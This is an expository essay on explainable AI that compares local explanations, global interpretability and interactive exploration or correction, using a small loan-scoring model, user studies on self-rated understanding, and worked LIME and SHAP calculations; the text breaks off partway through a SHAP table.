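# How local explanation, global interpretability and interaction make AI systems understandable to people

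## The three components and what counts as understanding

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that tries to make AI systems understandable to the people who build them, use them or live with their decisions. The idea is older than the name, and *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Schwalbe and Finzel, 2021) traces it to 1958. That year, the computer scientist John McCarthy proposed programs that reason over statements in a formal language, which people could read and, if necessary, change. The expert systems that followed also worked from explicit rules, which specialists helped to write. Most current systems don't work from explicit rules, which makes them hard to understand.

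A bank can write its own lending rule. It can also collect several thousand past loans, note which borrowers repaid, and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers in a mathematical function until the function's outputs fit the records. The result is a learned model, or simply a model, which is a function that turns an input (a new applicant's details) into an output (a score). The separate items of the input, such as the applicant's income, are its features. Nobody wrote the rule the model follows, so nobody can look it up. In a large neural network, the rule lies in the combined effect of millions or billions of numbers, and reading them one by one would reveal almost nothing about why a particular applicant scored 30. Such a model is therefore commonly called a black box.

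Secrecy, as well as complexity, can make a system opaque. For example, a lender may keep a simple formula confidential. Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) took this point from the computer scientist Ed Felten in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for the US defence research agency DARPA. A model can also be hard to follow even when its form is simple. A linear model just multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results, but Mueller and colleagues noted that with hundreds of weights it explains very little to a human reader.

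### One small model, three ways in

Suppose a model scores loan applicants on whether they have a steady job and whether they already have a loan. A higher score is better. Both features are yes/no, so there are only four possible combinations, and the whole model fits in a table.

| | No existing loan | Existing loan | Difference the loan makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No steady job** | 50 | 30 | −20 |
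| **Steady job** | 60 | 70 | +10 |

A local explanation is an account of why a model gave one particular output. For the applicant who has a loan and no job and who scored 30, a correct local explanation is that the score would have been 50 without the loan. This is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. Another common kind, feature attribution, describes how much each feature contributed to the score. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) compares local explanation to a doctor explaining one diagnosis to a patient without conveying the rest of her medical knowledge.

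The explanation can mislead when somebody applies it to another case. For an applicant with a steady job, removing the loan lowers the score from 70 to 60. So one applicant hears that the loan hurt and another that it helped. Both explanations are true, but they seem to contradict each other. People's explanations of their own decisions can seem contradictory in the same way. In an example from *Talking Back* (2025), a hiring panel justifies one choice by the candidate's PhD and publications, and another by industrial experience and grant income. Each reason holds for candidates like the one chosen, but neither is enough to predict what the panel would do with a candidate who is strong on one set of criteria and weak on the other.

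Global interpretability is the extent to which a person can grasp how a model behaves across all its inputs. Here a full grasp takes one line. Write *job* and *loan* as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and the model is

score = 50 + 10 × job − 20 × loan + 30 × job × loan.

The textbook chapter *Feature Interaction* splits a model of house values in the same way, into a constant, a term for each feature and a term for what the two features do together. (Statisticians call that last term an interaction, which is unrelated to people interacting with a system.) The 30 in the last term reverses the effect of the loan, so a loan helps only people with a steady job. Neither of the two explanations above includes this fact, but a reader could work it out by comparing them.

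The loan model is inherently interpretable, meaning it is simple enough for people to read directly. For a complex model, researchers often fit a simpler surrogate model that imitates it and let people read that instead. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggested that local and global explanations serve different purposes. A rejected loan applicant wants the reasons for that decision, while a scientist looking for general patterns or an auditor looking for bias needs to know what the model does overall. According to Mueller and colleagues, people also want the two kinds of explanation at different times. They want to know how a system works when they are first learning to use it, and why it did something once they are working with it.

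Interaction, the third component, includes exploration and correction. A person explores a model by asking questions and trying things out without changing it, and corrects it by changing the model itself, its training data or its rules. People exploring a model get answers from methods that show how the output changes when the input changes. *Towards Fair and Explainable AI using a Human-Centered AI Approach* (2023) matches these methods with the questions "what if", "why not" and "how to".

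The table shows what such questions can reveal and how a person can draw the wrong conclusion from them. The applicant who scored 30 would score 50 without the loan, a gain of 20, and 70 with the loan and a steady job, a gain of 40. With a steady job and no loan, the score is 60, lower than if the applicant gets the job and keeps the loan. Someone who asked only the first two questions might add the gains and wrongly predict 90. Only someone who also asks about the last combination discovers the rule. With four possible inputs, this takes three questions. With twenty yes/no features, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs, and what a person learns depends on which ones they think to try. Mueller and colleagues regarded it as an open question whether exploring single cases is enough for people to understand the whole system.

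People correct a model when they disagree with what it does. A loan officer, for example, may think that an existing loan should never raise an applicant's score. Schwalbe and Finzel described two ways she could correct the model. She can relabel examples in the training data and retrain the model, or she can constrain the learning process, in this case by ruling out any model in which a loan raises a score. Under that constraint, an applicant with a job and a loan can no longer score above one with only a job. But she must notice the score of 70 before she can know it needs correcting, so researchers tend to combine correction with explanation. *When a Relation Tells More Than a Concept* (2024) calls the combined approach explanatory interactive machine learning.

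### The proposal to combine them

Many researchers work on only one of these components. Researchers at the University of Bamberg in Germany developed the proposal that people need all three through their work on medical diagnosis. *Mutual Explanations for Cooperative Decision Making in Medicine* (Schmid and Finzel, 2020) describes a system that lets a medical expert ask for a verbal explanation of a classification, then correct the classification, the explanation or both. The system uses inductive logic programming, a kind of machine learning that produces explicit logical rules, so the expert's corrections can constrain which rules the model may use.

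Bruckert, Finzel and Schmid (2020), in *The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support*, widened this into a general programme called comprehensible AI, which combined three lines of research. Interpretable machine learning was to provide global interpretability, an understanding of how a model works that is available before it decides anything. Explainable AI, in their narrower use of the term, was to provide local explanations, given after the fact, of why the model produced a particular output. Interactive machine learning was to let people add their own knowledge to the system. In this account, the components depend on one another. The rules a system has learned will need repair because medical knowledge changes, and physicians cannot repair a wrong rule if they cannot understand the rules.

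Their worked example concerns colon tumours. How serious a tumour is depends on how tissues lie relative to each other, such as whether the tumour has grown past the muscle and into the fat. A verbal rule can express these relations, whereas a heatmap over a microscope image can only mark which areas mattered. In Bruckert and colleagues' procedure, the model classifies a new scan, and the physician accepts the result or asks for an explanation. After seeing an explanation, the physician accepts it or corrects it, for that scan or for the whole class of tumours, and the model adapts.

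Two earlier definitions of "comprehensible" were weaker, because neither required that the user be able to do anything. According to the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), comprehensibility in machine learning was the ability of a learning algorithm to represent what it had learned in a form people can understand, which is a property of the model alone. *What Does Explainable AI Really Mean?* (2017) allowed a comprehensible system to be opaque inside, as long as it produced symbols that a user could reason about, much as a physician explains a diagnosis to a patient without explaining how the laboratory tests work.

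Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy, built from more than fifty earlier surveys, sets four conditions for comprehensibility: local explanations, global explanations, a grasp of what the system is for, and interactivity. Their brief justification is that a readable presentation and the possibility of intervening both matter for understanding "in depth". Their definition of interactivity is looser than the medical programme's. A system counts as interactive if people can explore *or* correct it, so one that answers what-if questions but accepts no changes would qualify.

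None of this yet shows that combining the components works. Bruckert and colleagues called their paper a roadmap and did not test whether people who get all the components understand more than people who get one. A taxonomy can define a term to include interactivity, but whether a physician who can question or correct a model understands it better is an empirical question. Two years later, in *What is Missing in XAI So Far?*, Schmid and Wrede (2022) still listed explanatory dialogue and model correction among the field's gaps and called for more rigorous experiments with people.

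### Testing whether somebody understands

Deep understanding, the kind at issue here, carries over to new cases, including what would happen if things were different and where the model fails. Researchers can't inspect a person's mental model, the picture that person has of how a system works, so these experiments measure understanding through tasks. Doshi-Velez and Kim defined two that have become standard. In forward simulation, people receive an input and an explanation and predict the model's output. For example, they might be told that an applicant has a job and a loan, then predict the applicant's score. In counterfactual simulation, they also receive the output and work out what would have to change to produce a different one. If an applicant scored 30, they might have to work out what would raise the score to 70, and the answer could be a steady job, with the loan unchanged. *Rules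 or Weights?* (2026) uses this form, while Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, made the change themselves and had people predict the new output, because that is easier to run at scale. In a harder test, people have to identify the cases a model gets wrong or the faulty rule behind them. The easiest measure to collect is the self-rating, where people report how well they think they understand.

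Simulation tests can easily give misleading results. Some explanations include the model's output, so a person asked to predict the output for the same case can simply read it off. Hase and Bansal therefore tested people on cases other than the ones explained. They first measured how well people predicted after seeing examples without explanations, and counted only the improvement from explanations. They also balanced the cases between those the model got right and those it got wrong, because people could otherwise score well by giving the true answer and ignoring the model. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the before-and-after comparison to language models. The predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed question, first without an explanation and then with one.

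The best recent evidence against simply asking people whether they have understood comes from *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In the study, 200 people predicted how a simulated AI would sort curves into two classes. The class depended on a peak or a valley somewhere along the curve. A coloured overlay marked the place, and the experimenters shifted it to cover 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent of the correct stretch. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, then predicted 20 more without it. Guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time.

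| Overlap of the overlay with the decisive stretch | Mean correct predictions | Participants who agreed that they understood how the AI works |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69% | 59% |
| 70% | 54% | 40% |
| 55% | 53% | 37% |

In the two lower rows, people predicted barely better than chance, yet well over a third of them reported that they understood. Across the whole study, each of the five self-ratings had a correlation of at most 0.24 with actual performance. Hase and Bansal had similarly found, using real explanation methods, that people's ratings of an explanation's quality did not predict how much it helped them.

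It is hard to judge whether you have understood a model, because you would have to compare your picture of it with the model itself, and you have only the picture. *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations* (2023) therefore treats gaps between perceived understanding (what people say they know) and objective understanding (what they can show) as expected, since people hold misconceptions and cannot list what they have never thought of. Psychologists call the general tendency to overestimate one's understanding the illusion of explanatory depth. In *Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025), a study of explainer videos, learners in the lowest quarter by tested knowledge overrated themselves most, while those at the top slightly underrated themselves. Some of that pattern would appear in any comparison of two imperfect measures, so the size of the real effect is uncertain.

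People overrate their understanding by varying amounts, so researchers cannot correct for it by subtracting a fixed amount. *Better Together?* (2024) describes participants whose understanding improved with explanations while their ratings of it did not keep pace, apparently because the explanations made them aware of how much more there was to know. A falling self-rating can therefore be a sign of learning. The survey *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) reports a milder case, in which explanations that revealed a model's workings raised objective understanding but left perceived understanding about the same.

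Self-ratings have some value. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics* (2020), 147 people read one explicit rule and answered questions about it, and those who were more confident scored higher. Baer and colleagues also found weak to moderate correlations, between 0.28 and 0.43, when the overlay was exactly right. It seems that people can judge their own understanding fairly well when the information they are given is accurate and simple. But with a real black box, neither they nor the researcher can usually be sure that the information meets those conditions.

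Accurate predictions do not always show understanding, either. Of the 51 people who saw the fully correct overlay, 23 predicted at least 80 percent of the test curves correctly. When asked what the AI was looking for, 12 of them named the peaks and valleys, nine named something else and two reported no pattern. Some may have struggled to put a shape into words. Baer and colleagues suggested that others may have learned to use the overlay without forming an accurate picture of the rule. A test made up only of predictions would have counted them all as understanding it.

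## Conceptual arguments for and against each component

Some of the people who predicted the simulated AI's answers well could not say what it was looking for. Whether they understood it depends on whether understanding means being able to do something or being able to state something. Buschmeier and colleagues, in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, count both as understanding. They use "enabledness" for knowing how to do something and "comprehension" for knowing that something is the case, and each can range from shallow to deep. On this account, those participants had gained some enabledness but little comprehension.

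### What makes understanding deep

One example is a short computer program that prints a counting song, starting at 99 bottles and repeating a verse while a counter stays above zero. A student with shallow comprehension knows that the program prints the song and when the verse repeats. A student with deep comprehension also sees that the program will end because each verse lowers the counter, and notices that one line will come out as "1 bottles". Shallow enabledness is enough to make the song start at 77, but fixing the grammar takes deep enabledness because the student has to rearrange the program.

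Comprehension and practical skill don't always occur together. Native English speakers use "I am reading" and "I read" correctly without being able to explain the difference, and someone who has studied hand spinning may know all about fibres and wheels but still produce a thread that breaks. Buschmeier and colleagues think people rarely have one with almost none of the other, because complex skills need some comprehension and practice tends to deepen it. They also don't give a fixed definition of "deep", because the depth a person needs changes with the subject and the goal. Anyone who claims that deep understanding requires a certain component therefore has to say what the understanding is for.

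*Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (Speith, Crook and colleagues, 2024) lists what a person who understands an AI system can do, leaving aside what goes on in their head. It illustrates six groups of these abilities with a system that ranks job applicants.

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Recognising | The hiring manager sees that the output places April tenth |
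| Assessing | April judges whether a protected attribute counted against her |
| Predicting | A job consultant foresees that a company's system will rank April highly |
| Intervening | April rewrites her application to raise her rank, or a developer alters the system |
| Explaining | Somebody describes how the parts of the system combined to produce a rank |
| Designing | A developer specifies all the parts of a system that meets set standards of accuracy and fairness |

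The abilities further down the list tend to be harder, but people can have a harder one without an easier one. Someone who knows how the system calculates ranks but nothing about the job can explain April's rank but can't judge whether it is appropriate. Speith and colleagues also argue that designers should aim for whichever ability the purpose requires. A manager who only follows the ranking needs little more than to recognise what it means.

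Predicting and intervening both involve what-if questions. The philosopher James Woodward held that to explain something is to show what would have happened if things had been different. Páez (2020), in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, uses this idea to separate knowing a cause from understanding it. Many people know that greenhouse gases warm the planet but can't say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after a volcanic eruption the size of Krakatoa's. They know why the planet is warming without understanding why. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez later adopted a stricter version from the philosophers Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, who equate understanding with the ability to draw correct what-if conclusions. By that standard, the value of each component depends on which what-if questions it helps people answer.

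### Local explanations and the reach of a single case

The best argument for local explanations is that they answer the question people ask. *Finding Uncommon Ground* (Spillner, Zargham and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier survey of AI practitioners, which found that non-experts mostly want an explanation when a system has surprised them. In the paper's example, a household robot puts a birthday cake on the patio and its owner asks why. She already knows that the icing must stay cool. She wants to know why the cake isn't in the fridge, and the answer is that it doesn't fit. A full account of the robot's rules for storing food would include this answer along with hundreds of others she doesn't need.

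One objection is that a local explanation may answer only one what-if question. The loan applicant who learns what her score would have been without the loan does not learn how a steady job would change it. Páez concludes from cases like this that understanding a decision involves understanding part of the model, because answering further what-if questions about the decision takes some knowledge of the model.

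Defenders of local explanations can reply that many people only need to understand a single decision. April wants to know whether her own rejection was unfair, and for this Speith and colleagues require only that she can assess what led to it. An auditor, by contrast, has to predict that the system will keep meeting a fairness standard, which no explanation of April's case could show. This is a good defence of local explanations for people concerned only with one past decision. It doesn't cover an applicant who wants to know what to change before she applies again, because she may well change two things at once.

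### Accounts of the whole model, and how false they can be

People who need to predict new cases have the strongest reason to want an account of the whole model. Past accuracy is not enough, because it can depend on a pattern that won't hold later. Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, describes how an image classifier can learn to identify wolves by snow because all the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow. An explanation of one photograph might reveal the snow, but not how widely the classifier relies on it. Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that explaining systems piece by piece does not show how they work as a whole, which people need to know for the systems to be safe.

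It is less clear how much of a model's internal workings such an account must cover. Psychologists distinguish mechanistic understanding, which concerns parts and processes, from functional understanding, which concerns purposes. For example, an alarm clock beeps because a circuit has closed (mechanistic) and because its owner wants to wake up at seven (functional). Functional understanding of a model covers its purpose and which outputs go with which inputs. Páez considers this too little, because people with only functional understanding trust the model as they would an oracle and cannot work out who is to blame if it does unexpected harm.

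Páez's remedy, the surrogate model, does not fit this criticism well. Researchers usually fit a surrogate to a model's inputs and outputs, so a decision tree that imitates a neural network contains no information about the network's parts. By Páez's own distinction, the tree seems to offer functional understanding of a wider range of cases. That may be enough to answer what-if questions about inputs, but someone repairing the network needs to know about its parts.

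The most serious objection to global accounts is that they have to simplify. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Páez quotes, argued that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would make the model unnecessary, so any explanation worth having alongside the model must be partly wrong. Demichelis makes a similar point with a Jorge Luis Borges story in which mapmakers draw an empire at full size and later generations find the map useless. This objection is weaker against local explanations. "Without the loan, the score would have been 50" is completely true and much shorter than the model, because it covers one change to one case.

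Páez replies that a partly false account can still give understanding if it is "true enough", a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. A subway map distorts distances, but passengers can rely on it because the lines, stations and connections are right. An engineer can use Newton's physics, which is strictly false, to find out why a bridge collapsed. Whether an account is true enough depends on what people use it for, and users must know where it is inaccurate.

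The loan model shows how much this last condition demands. Suppose an analyst fits a surrogate that gives the job and the loan one fixed effect each. The best fit, by least squares over the four possible applicants, is

score = 42.5 + 25 × job − 5 × loan.

| Applicant | Model's score | Surrogate's score |
|---|---|---|
| No job, no loan | 50 | 42.5 |
| No job, loan | 30 | 37.5 |
| Job, no loan | 60 | 67.5 |
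| Job, loan | 70 | 62.5 |

If the bank approves everyone who scores at least 55, the surrogate gets all four decisions right, so it is accurate enough for someone who wants to predict approvals. But it also implies that an applicant with a job would gain 5 points by paying off her loan, when she would lose 10. An adviser who relied on it would give harmful advice and could not detect the error from the four decisions. The analyst could add a note about people who have both a job and a loan, but that would make the surrogate nearly the same as the original rule. For a model with thousands of such exceptions, the notes might be as hard to understand as the model.

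Some philosophers deny that explaining a neural network requires any falsehood. Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that networks are already explainable by the ordinary standards of science. A full description of the weights and the input explains the output, and this is still an explanation even when the network's complexity makes it hard to understand. What they call interpretation turns it into an explanation that people can understand more easily. Páez objects that nobody can connect the weights to the input features, because the effect of each input depends on all the others. Páez also argues that nobody can verify which of many equivalent sets of weights produced an output. This second point is weak, since anyone who has the trained network can read its weights from a file. Both sides accept that people don't understand a network by reading its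 weights, so their disagreement over the word "explanation" matters little to whether people can understand AI systems.

### Whether interaction is part of understanding

People bring different knowledge and goals to an explanation, and interaction lets them get the information they lack. Buschmeier and colleagues describe a client who knows how to read counterfactual explanations but not how banks decide on loans. After the bank's website rejects her request, she asks about her income and the loan's amount, length and purpose. She learns that these inputs depend on one another and that small changes to several may help more than a large change to one. By trying further changes, she gets better at predicting the decision.

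The client had to work out for herself what to ask. Buschmeier and colleagues would prefer a system that tracks how well she understands and adapts, so that she and the system build the explanation together. Spillner and colleagues propose a similar approach for the robot, which would use its memory of earlier exchanges to estimate what its owner doesn't yet know. A fixed explanation can't adjust to what each person understands.

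Páez doubts that people can learn much from trying out inputs. They see which outputs follow, but any general rule they form has "a very weak inductive base", and Páez doesn't count this as genuine what-if reasoning, which must draw on knowledge of how the model works. The objection holds for inputs that people haven't tried, but it is too strong as a general claim, because every trial correctly answers one what-if question. In the four-row loan model, somebody can try every combination and so doesn't need to generalise. This isn't practical when a model has many features, so people must generalise to answer nearly all what-if questions about it.

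A deeper objection is that interaction is only a means to understanding. If two people can answer the same what-if questions about a lending model, they seem to understand it equally well, even if one asked it a hundred questions and the other read a page. Páez gives the example of an orrery, a moving model of the solar system, which can help somebody understand why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. Someone who learns this from an orrery still understands it after the orrery is put away.

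The best reply in defence of interaction is that some knowledge is know-how, which people get by practising. Nobody learns to spin wool from a book alone. But this makes interaction a cause of understanding rather than part of it, just as practice is a cause of skill. The reply also applies less well to a short lending rule, which people can practise using with pencil and paper. Steering a complicated system towards a result is more like spinning, and there may well be no substitute for practising on the system itself.

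Demichelis, whose article appeared in English in March 2026, gives exchange with others a larger role. He argues that understanding "cannot be formalized" and that we need an exchange with people to know whether they have understood. He notes that even the papers that introduced LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods of local explanation, relied on human judgement to show that their explanations made sense. As stated, his claim is about evidence of understanding. It doesn't show that people need the exchange in order to understand, since a pupil may have understood a lesson before the teacher asks questions to check.

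Demichelis adds that only people's own sense that they have understood can serve as evidence. This claim is hard to reconcile with the experiment on shifted overlays, where people's self-ratings were a poor guide to how well they predicted. Prediction tests are also exchanges in a broad sense, and they compare people's answers with what the model does.

Demichelis has another argument, which might show that exchange does more than test understanding. He starts from the philosopher W. V. Quine's example of a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word could mean the rabbit, its ears or its posture, and the linguist can only narrow down the meaning from context. Demichelis thinks that neural networks learn categories in much the same way and that no explicit rule captures how they apply them. If so, people would have to learn a network's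 categories from many examples of their use, as they learn words. This is a reason to expect interaction to matter for neural networks, but it doesn't show that people need interaction to understand a model whose rule is already written out.

### What explanations cannot teach on their own

A person can know how a model works without knowing when it is wrong. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, separated these kinds of knowledge and asked which of them an explanation can improve. For any case *x*, they define

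- *f*(*x*), the true answer, such as whether an applicant would repay a loan;
- *g*(*x*), the model's answer, such as whether it predicts that she would repay;
- *z*(*x*), the model's error, which is 1 if *f*(*x*) and *g*(*x*) differ and 0 if they agree.

People have their own beliefs about all three, and their understanding improves as those beliefs get closer to the real values. They also have what Chen and colleagues call intuitions, which are their existing beliefs about the task, such as that debts make loans harder to repay. Intuitions can be wrong. The common explanation methods use only *g*, working out how the model treats its inputs without consulting the true answers.

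When people cannot see the model's prediction, an explanation can help them guess *g*(*x*) because it carries information about *g*. This is the first theorem, and it needs no assumption about intuitions.

If people can see the prediction, they have nothing left to guess about *g* for this case. They still don't know the correct answer or whether the prediction is wrong. When there are only two possible answers, knowing the prediction and whether it is wrong also tells them the correct answer, so these are the same question.

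When people already know the true answer, they can spot a model's errors without an explanation. For example, a reader can tell whether an article is about sport and compare her judgement with the model's label. In other tasks, such as predicting who will repay a loan, people don't know the answer. Once the model *g* and the case are given, an explanation derived only from *g* carries no further information about the true answer *f*(*x*). By the second theorem, such an explanation cannot improve people's understanding of the truth or of the model's errors beyond what the prediction gives them. A person with no intuitions about the task can therefore do no better than accept the prediction, and a team of that person and the model cannot outperform both the person alone and the model alone.

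Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language. An explanation highlights the word "basketball" in an article that the model labelled as sport. The alien learns that the model connects this string of symbols with sport and can use that to predict other labels, but it cannot tell whether the label is correct.

The argument depends on the strong assumption that the prediction is already the best answer the model can give. This rules out models that compute something useful about an applicant but give it too little weight. An explanation that revealed such a mistake could help even a person with no intuitions. The theorems also concern people who rationally use all the information they have, so the results set an upper limit and do not predict what real people will do.

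Chen and colleagues extend the argument from single cases to people's understanding of the whole model. They conclude that, without intuitions, people who see more predictions learn about *g* but nothing about *f* or *z* beyond what follows from *g*. The same reasoning applies to exploration, because the answers to what-if questions also come from the model. People can add information to the model by correcting it, but only if they already know something about the task.

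Intuitions matter because people can check an explanation against them. The loan officer who thinks that an existing loan should never raise a score has a reason to suspect an error when she learns that one did. She could be mistaken, since people who already manage a loan and a job may be reliable borrowers. Chen and colleagues first suggest that people can rightly distrust a detector of fake hotel reviews that relies on the word "Chicago". They then explain that the word is informative, partly because people who invent a review of a Chicago hotel tend to leave out specific details such as the neighbourhood. A person who dismissed the explanation would have missed a chance to learn something true about fake reviews.

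An explanation can reveal an error, teach a new fact or mislead, and people need information from outside the model to tell which. Chen and colleagues suggest reporting how often the model has been right in similar cases, which developers can measure by comparing its predictions with known answers.

Their experiment shows how intuitions affect what people accept. They asked 242 people to guess from age and education whether somebody earned more than $50,000 a year, and showed them an invented model's prediction and a highlighted feature. Participants agreed with the model 54 percent of the time when the features had their real names, and 71 percent of the time when the features were called "A" and "B", which left people little basis for their own guesses.

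A closer comparison used the 70 people who believed that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. When the model's prediction matched these beliefs, people agreed with it 91 percent of the time if the model highlighted education and 84 percent if it highlighted age. When the model predicted the opposite, they agreed in at most a quarter of cases, whichever feature it highlighted. Changing the explanation thus shifted agreement by 7 points, while changing the prediction shifted it by roughly 60 to 70. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment does not directly test their theorems. It measured whether people accepted the model's answers, which they can do without knowing whether the answers are right.

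### Testing the claim that people need all three

The comprehensible AI proposal, taken as a claim about every model, has simple counterexamples. Suppose a bank has retired the loan model and only its one-line formula survives, on paper. Nobody can question or correct the model, but an auditor who reads the formula can still work out any score, say what would have changed it and see that it favors people with steady jobs. She can do this without interacting with the model or being given any local explanations, though she can now write one for any applicant.

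A person who understands a formula by reading it may have explored it in her head by working through cases. If that counts as interaction, as a defender might argue, then every careful reader interacts, and the claim that understanding requires interaction no longer implies anything about what a system must offer.

People can also manage without being given a global account, such as a formula or a surrogate model. An applicant who asks all three what-if questions about the loan model ends up with a grasp of the whole model. Deep understanding requires some global grasp almost by definition, because it has to carry over to new cases, but she can get that grasp by asking questions.

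Even together, the three components may not be enough. Deep understanding includes knowing where a model fails, and if Chen and colleagues are right, a person who knows nothing about borrowers can't learn this from the model, however many explanations she reads or questions she asks. She needs a fourth ingredient, either knowledge of the task or a record of what happened to past applicants. The Bamberg researchers assumed that users would have task knowledge because they designed their system for physicians.

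These counterexamples don't refute a weaker version of the claim. The formula is easy to understand because it is short, and Páez cites the warning that a long rule list or a deep decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. When nobody can read the whole model, the components might make up for one another's faults. A surrogate would give people a general picture that is wrong in places, local explanations would be accurate about single cases, and exploration would let people check where the general picture fails. Correction would then let them act on what they found. This is plausible, but it is a claim about what people do with large models, so a definition of understanding cannot establish it.

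Argument alone can't show how long a rule list can get before reading it is no longer enough to understand the model, or whether people who receive a simplified account remember the warning that came with it. It also can't show whether they ask the what-if questions that would expose a mistake or only those that confirm what they already think, or how long any of this takes. Páez noted in 2019 that a large survey of explanation methods contained no real experiments on the time people need to understand an explanatory model. Whether a local explanation supports conclusions about other cases is partly a mathematical question and depends on the model and the explanation method.

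## What mathematics shows about explanations of single decisions

The explanation scope of a local explanation is the set of conclusions it supports. Determining it requires a precise definition of a local explanation. *Explaining Neural Networks in Preference Learning* (Fossemò, Mignosi and colleagues, 2026) gives a definition that also covers explanations of whole models.

They start with a model *f* and a class of simpler candidate models, such as all linear formulas or all short rule lists. For any region *A* of the possible inputs, L(T, f, A) is the error a candidate *T* makes when it imitates *f* on that region, and Ω(T) is the complexity of *T*, for example its number of rules. The candidate *T* is an explanation of *f* on *A* if

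L(T, f, A) ≤ (lowest error of any candidate on A) + ε, and Ω(T) ≤ κ,

where ε is a tolerance and κ is a limit on complexity. The explanation is global if *A* covers all the inputs that matter for the task, and local if *A* covers only inputs within some distance *r* of one case. Nothing else in the definition changes.

The loan model shows how much the region matters. Its scores are 70 for an applicant with a job and a loan, 60 for a job only, 30 for a loan only and 50 for neither. Take the applicant with both, allow only linear formulas, and measure distance by the number of features that differ. Within a distance of 1 are the applicant herself, the one with only a job and the one with only a loan. The formula

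score = 20 + 40 × job + 10 × loan

gives all three scores exactly, but it gives the applicant with neither feature 20 instead of 50. At a distance of 2 the region contains everyone, and the best linear formula is the surrogate from the previous section, 42.5 + 25 × job − 5 × loan. A loan is worth 10 points in the small region and −5 in the large one.

The surrogate is wrong by 7.5 points for every applicant, yet it meets the definition with ε = 0. The definition only requires an error close to the lowest that any candidate achieves, and that error may still be large. Anyone who receives such an explanation also needs to know how large the error is.

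Explanations often fit better over small regions. The textbook chapter *Scope of Interpretability* gives the example of apartment prices, which may not rise linearly with size overall but may do so almost linearly between 90 and 110 square metres. It also describes explanations for groups of cases, which cover regions of intermediate size.

### LIME: a linear fit near one case

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, puts this definition into practice. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, first describe the input as a list of parts that people recognise, such as the words of a message or the patches of a picture. The program then removes parts at random to create thousands of variants, runs the model on each and fits a linear formula *g* to the outputs. Variants that resemble the original input *x* count for more. The fit minimises

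Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

where the sum runs over the variants *z*, *D* is the distance from the original, and σ controls how quickly the weight π falls with distance. In this case Ω caps the number of parts that the formula may use.

The choice of σ can reverse the explanation. Suppose LIME explains the score of the applicant with a job and a loan, using each of the four possible applicants once. She has weight 1, each applicant who differs from her in one feature has weight *w*, and the applicant who differs in both has weight *w*².

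| Weight *w* | Points for the job | Points for the loan |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +37.3 | +7.3 |
| 0.25 | +34 | +4 |
| 0.5 | +30 | 0 |
| 1 | +25 | −5 |

With a weight of 1, distance makes no difference, so LIME reproduces the global surrogate. As the weight approaches 0, the points approach +40 and +10, the exact effects of removing one feature from this applicant. A reader who sees only one row can't tell how wide a region its numbers apply to.

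LIME is suited to finding which parts of an input a model relied on. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94 percent of messages outside its training set. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22 percent of the training messages, and 99 percent of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection that would not help it classify messages from other sources.

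LIME does not show what the model does far from the case, and it may also describe nearby cases poorly. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear formula will accurately reflect what the model computes if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input. They suggest measuring and reporting how well the formula fits the model on the variants of the input. A list of the input's parts can also be the wrong kind of explanation. If a model labels sepia photographs as "retro", no list of patches can explain why, because the colour is in all of them. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) points out that the fitting procedure adds further uncertainty.

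### Shapley values: dividing the credit for a score

In game theory, Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) used them to build SHAP, a method which treats a model's input features as the players. SHAP divides the difference between one applicant's score and the average score among that applicant's features.

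For a set *S* of features, let v(S) be the model's average output over inputs that share the applicant's values for those features. If *F* is the set of all features, the attribution to feature *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*, and |S| is the number of features in *S*. In effect, the calculation reveals the applicant's features one at a time, in every possible order. It records how far the expected score moves when feature *i* appears and averages these movements over all the orders.

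With two features there are only two orders. Suppose all four kinds of applicant are equally likely, so the expected score is 52.5 before anything is known. For the applicant with a job and a loan:

- If the job comes first, the expected score rises to 65 and the loan then takes it to 70. The job adds 12.5 and the loan adds 5.
- If the loan comes first, the expected score falls to 50 and the job then takes it to 70. The loan subtracts 2.5 and the job adds 20.

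The averages are +16.25 for the job and +1.25 for the loan, which add up to the 17.5-point difference between 52.5 and 70. The same calculation works for the other applicants, and it also assigns a positive or negative contribution to not having a job or loan.

| Applicant | Score | Attribution to job status | Attribution to loan status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job and loan | 70 | +16.25 | +1.25 |
| Loan only | 30 | −16.25 | −6.25 |
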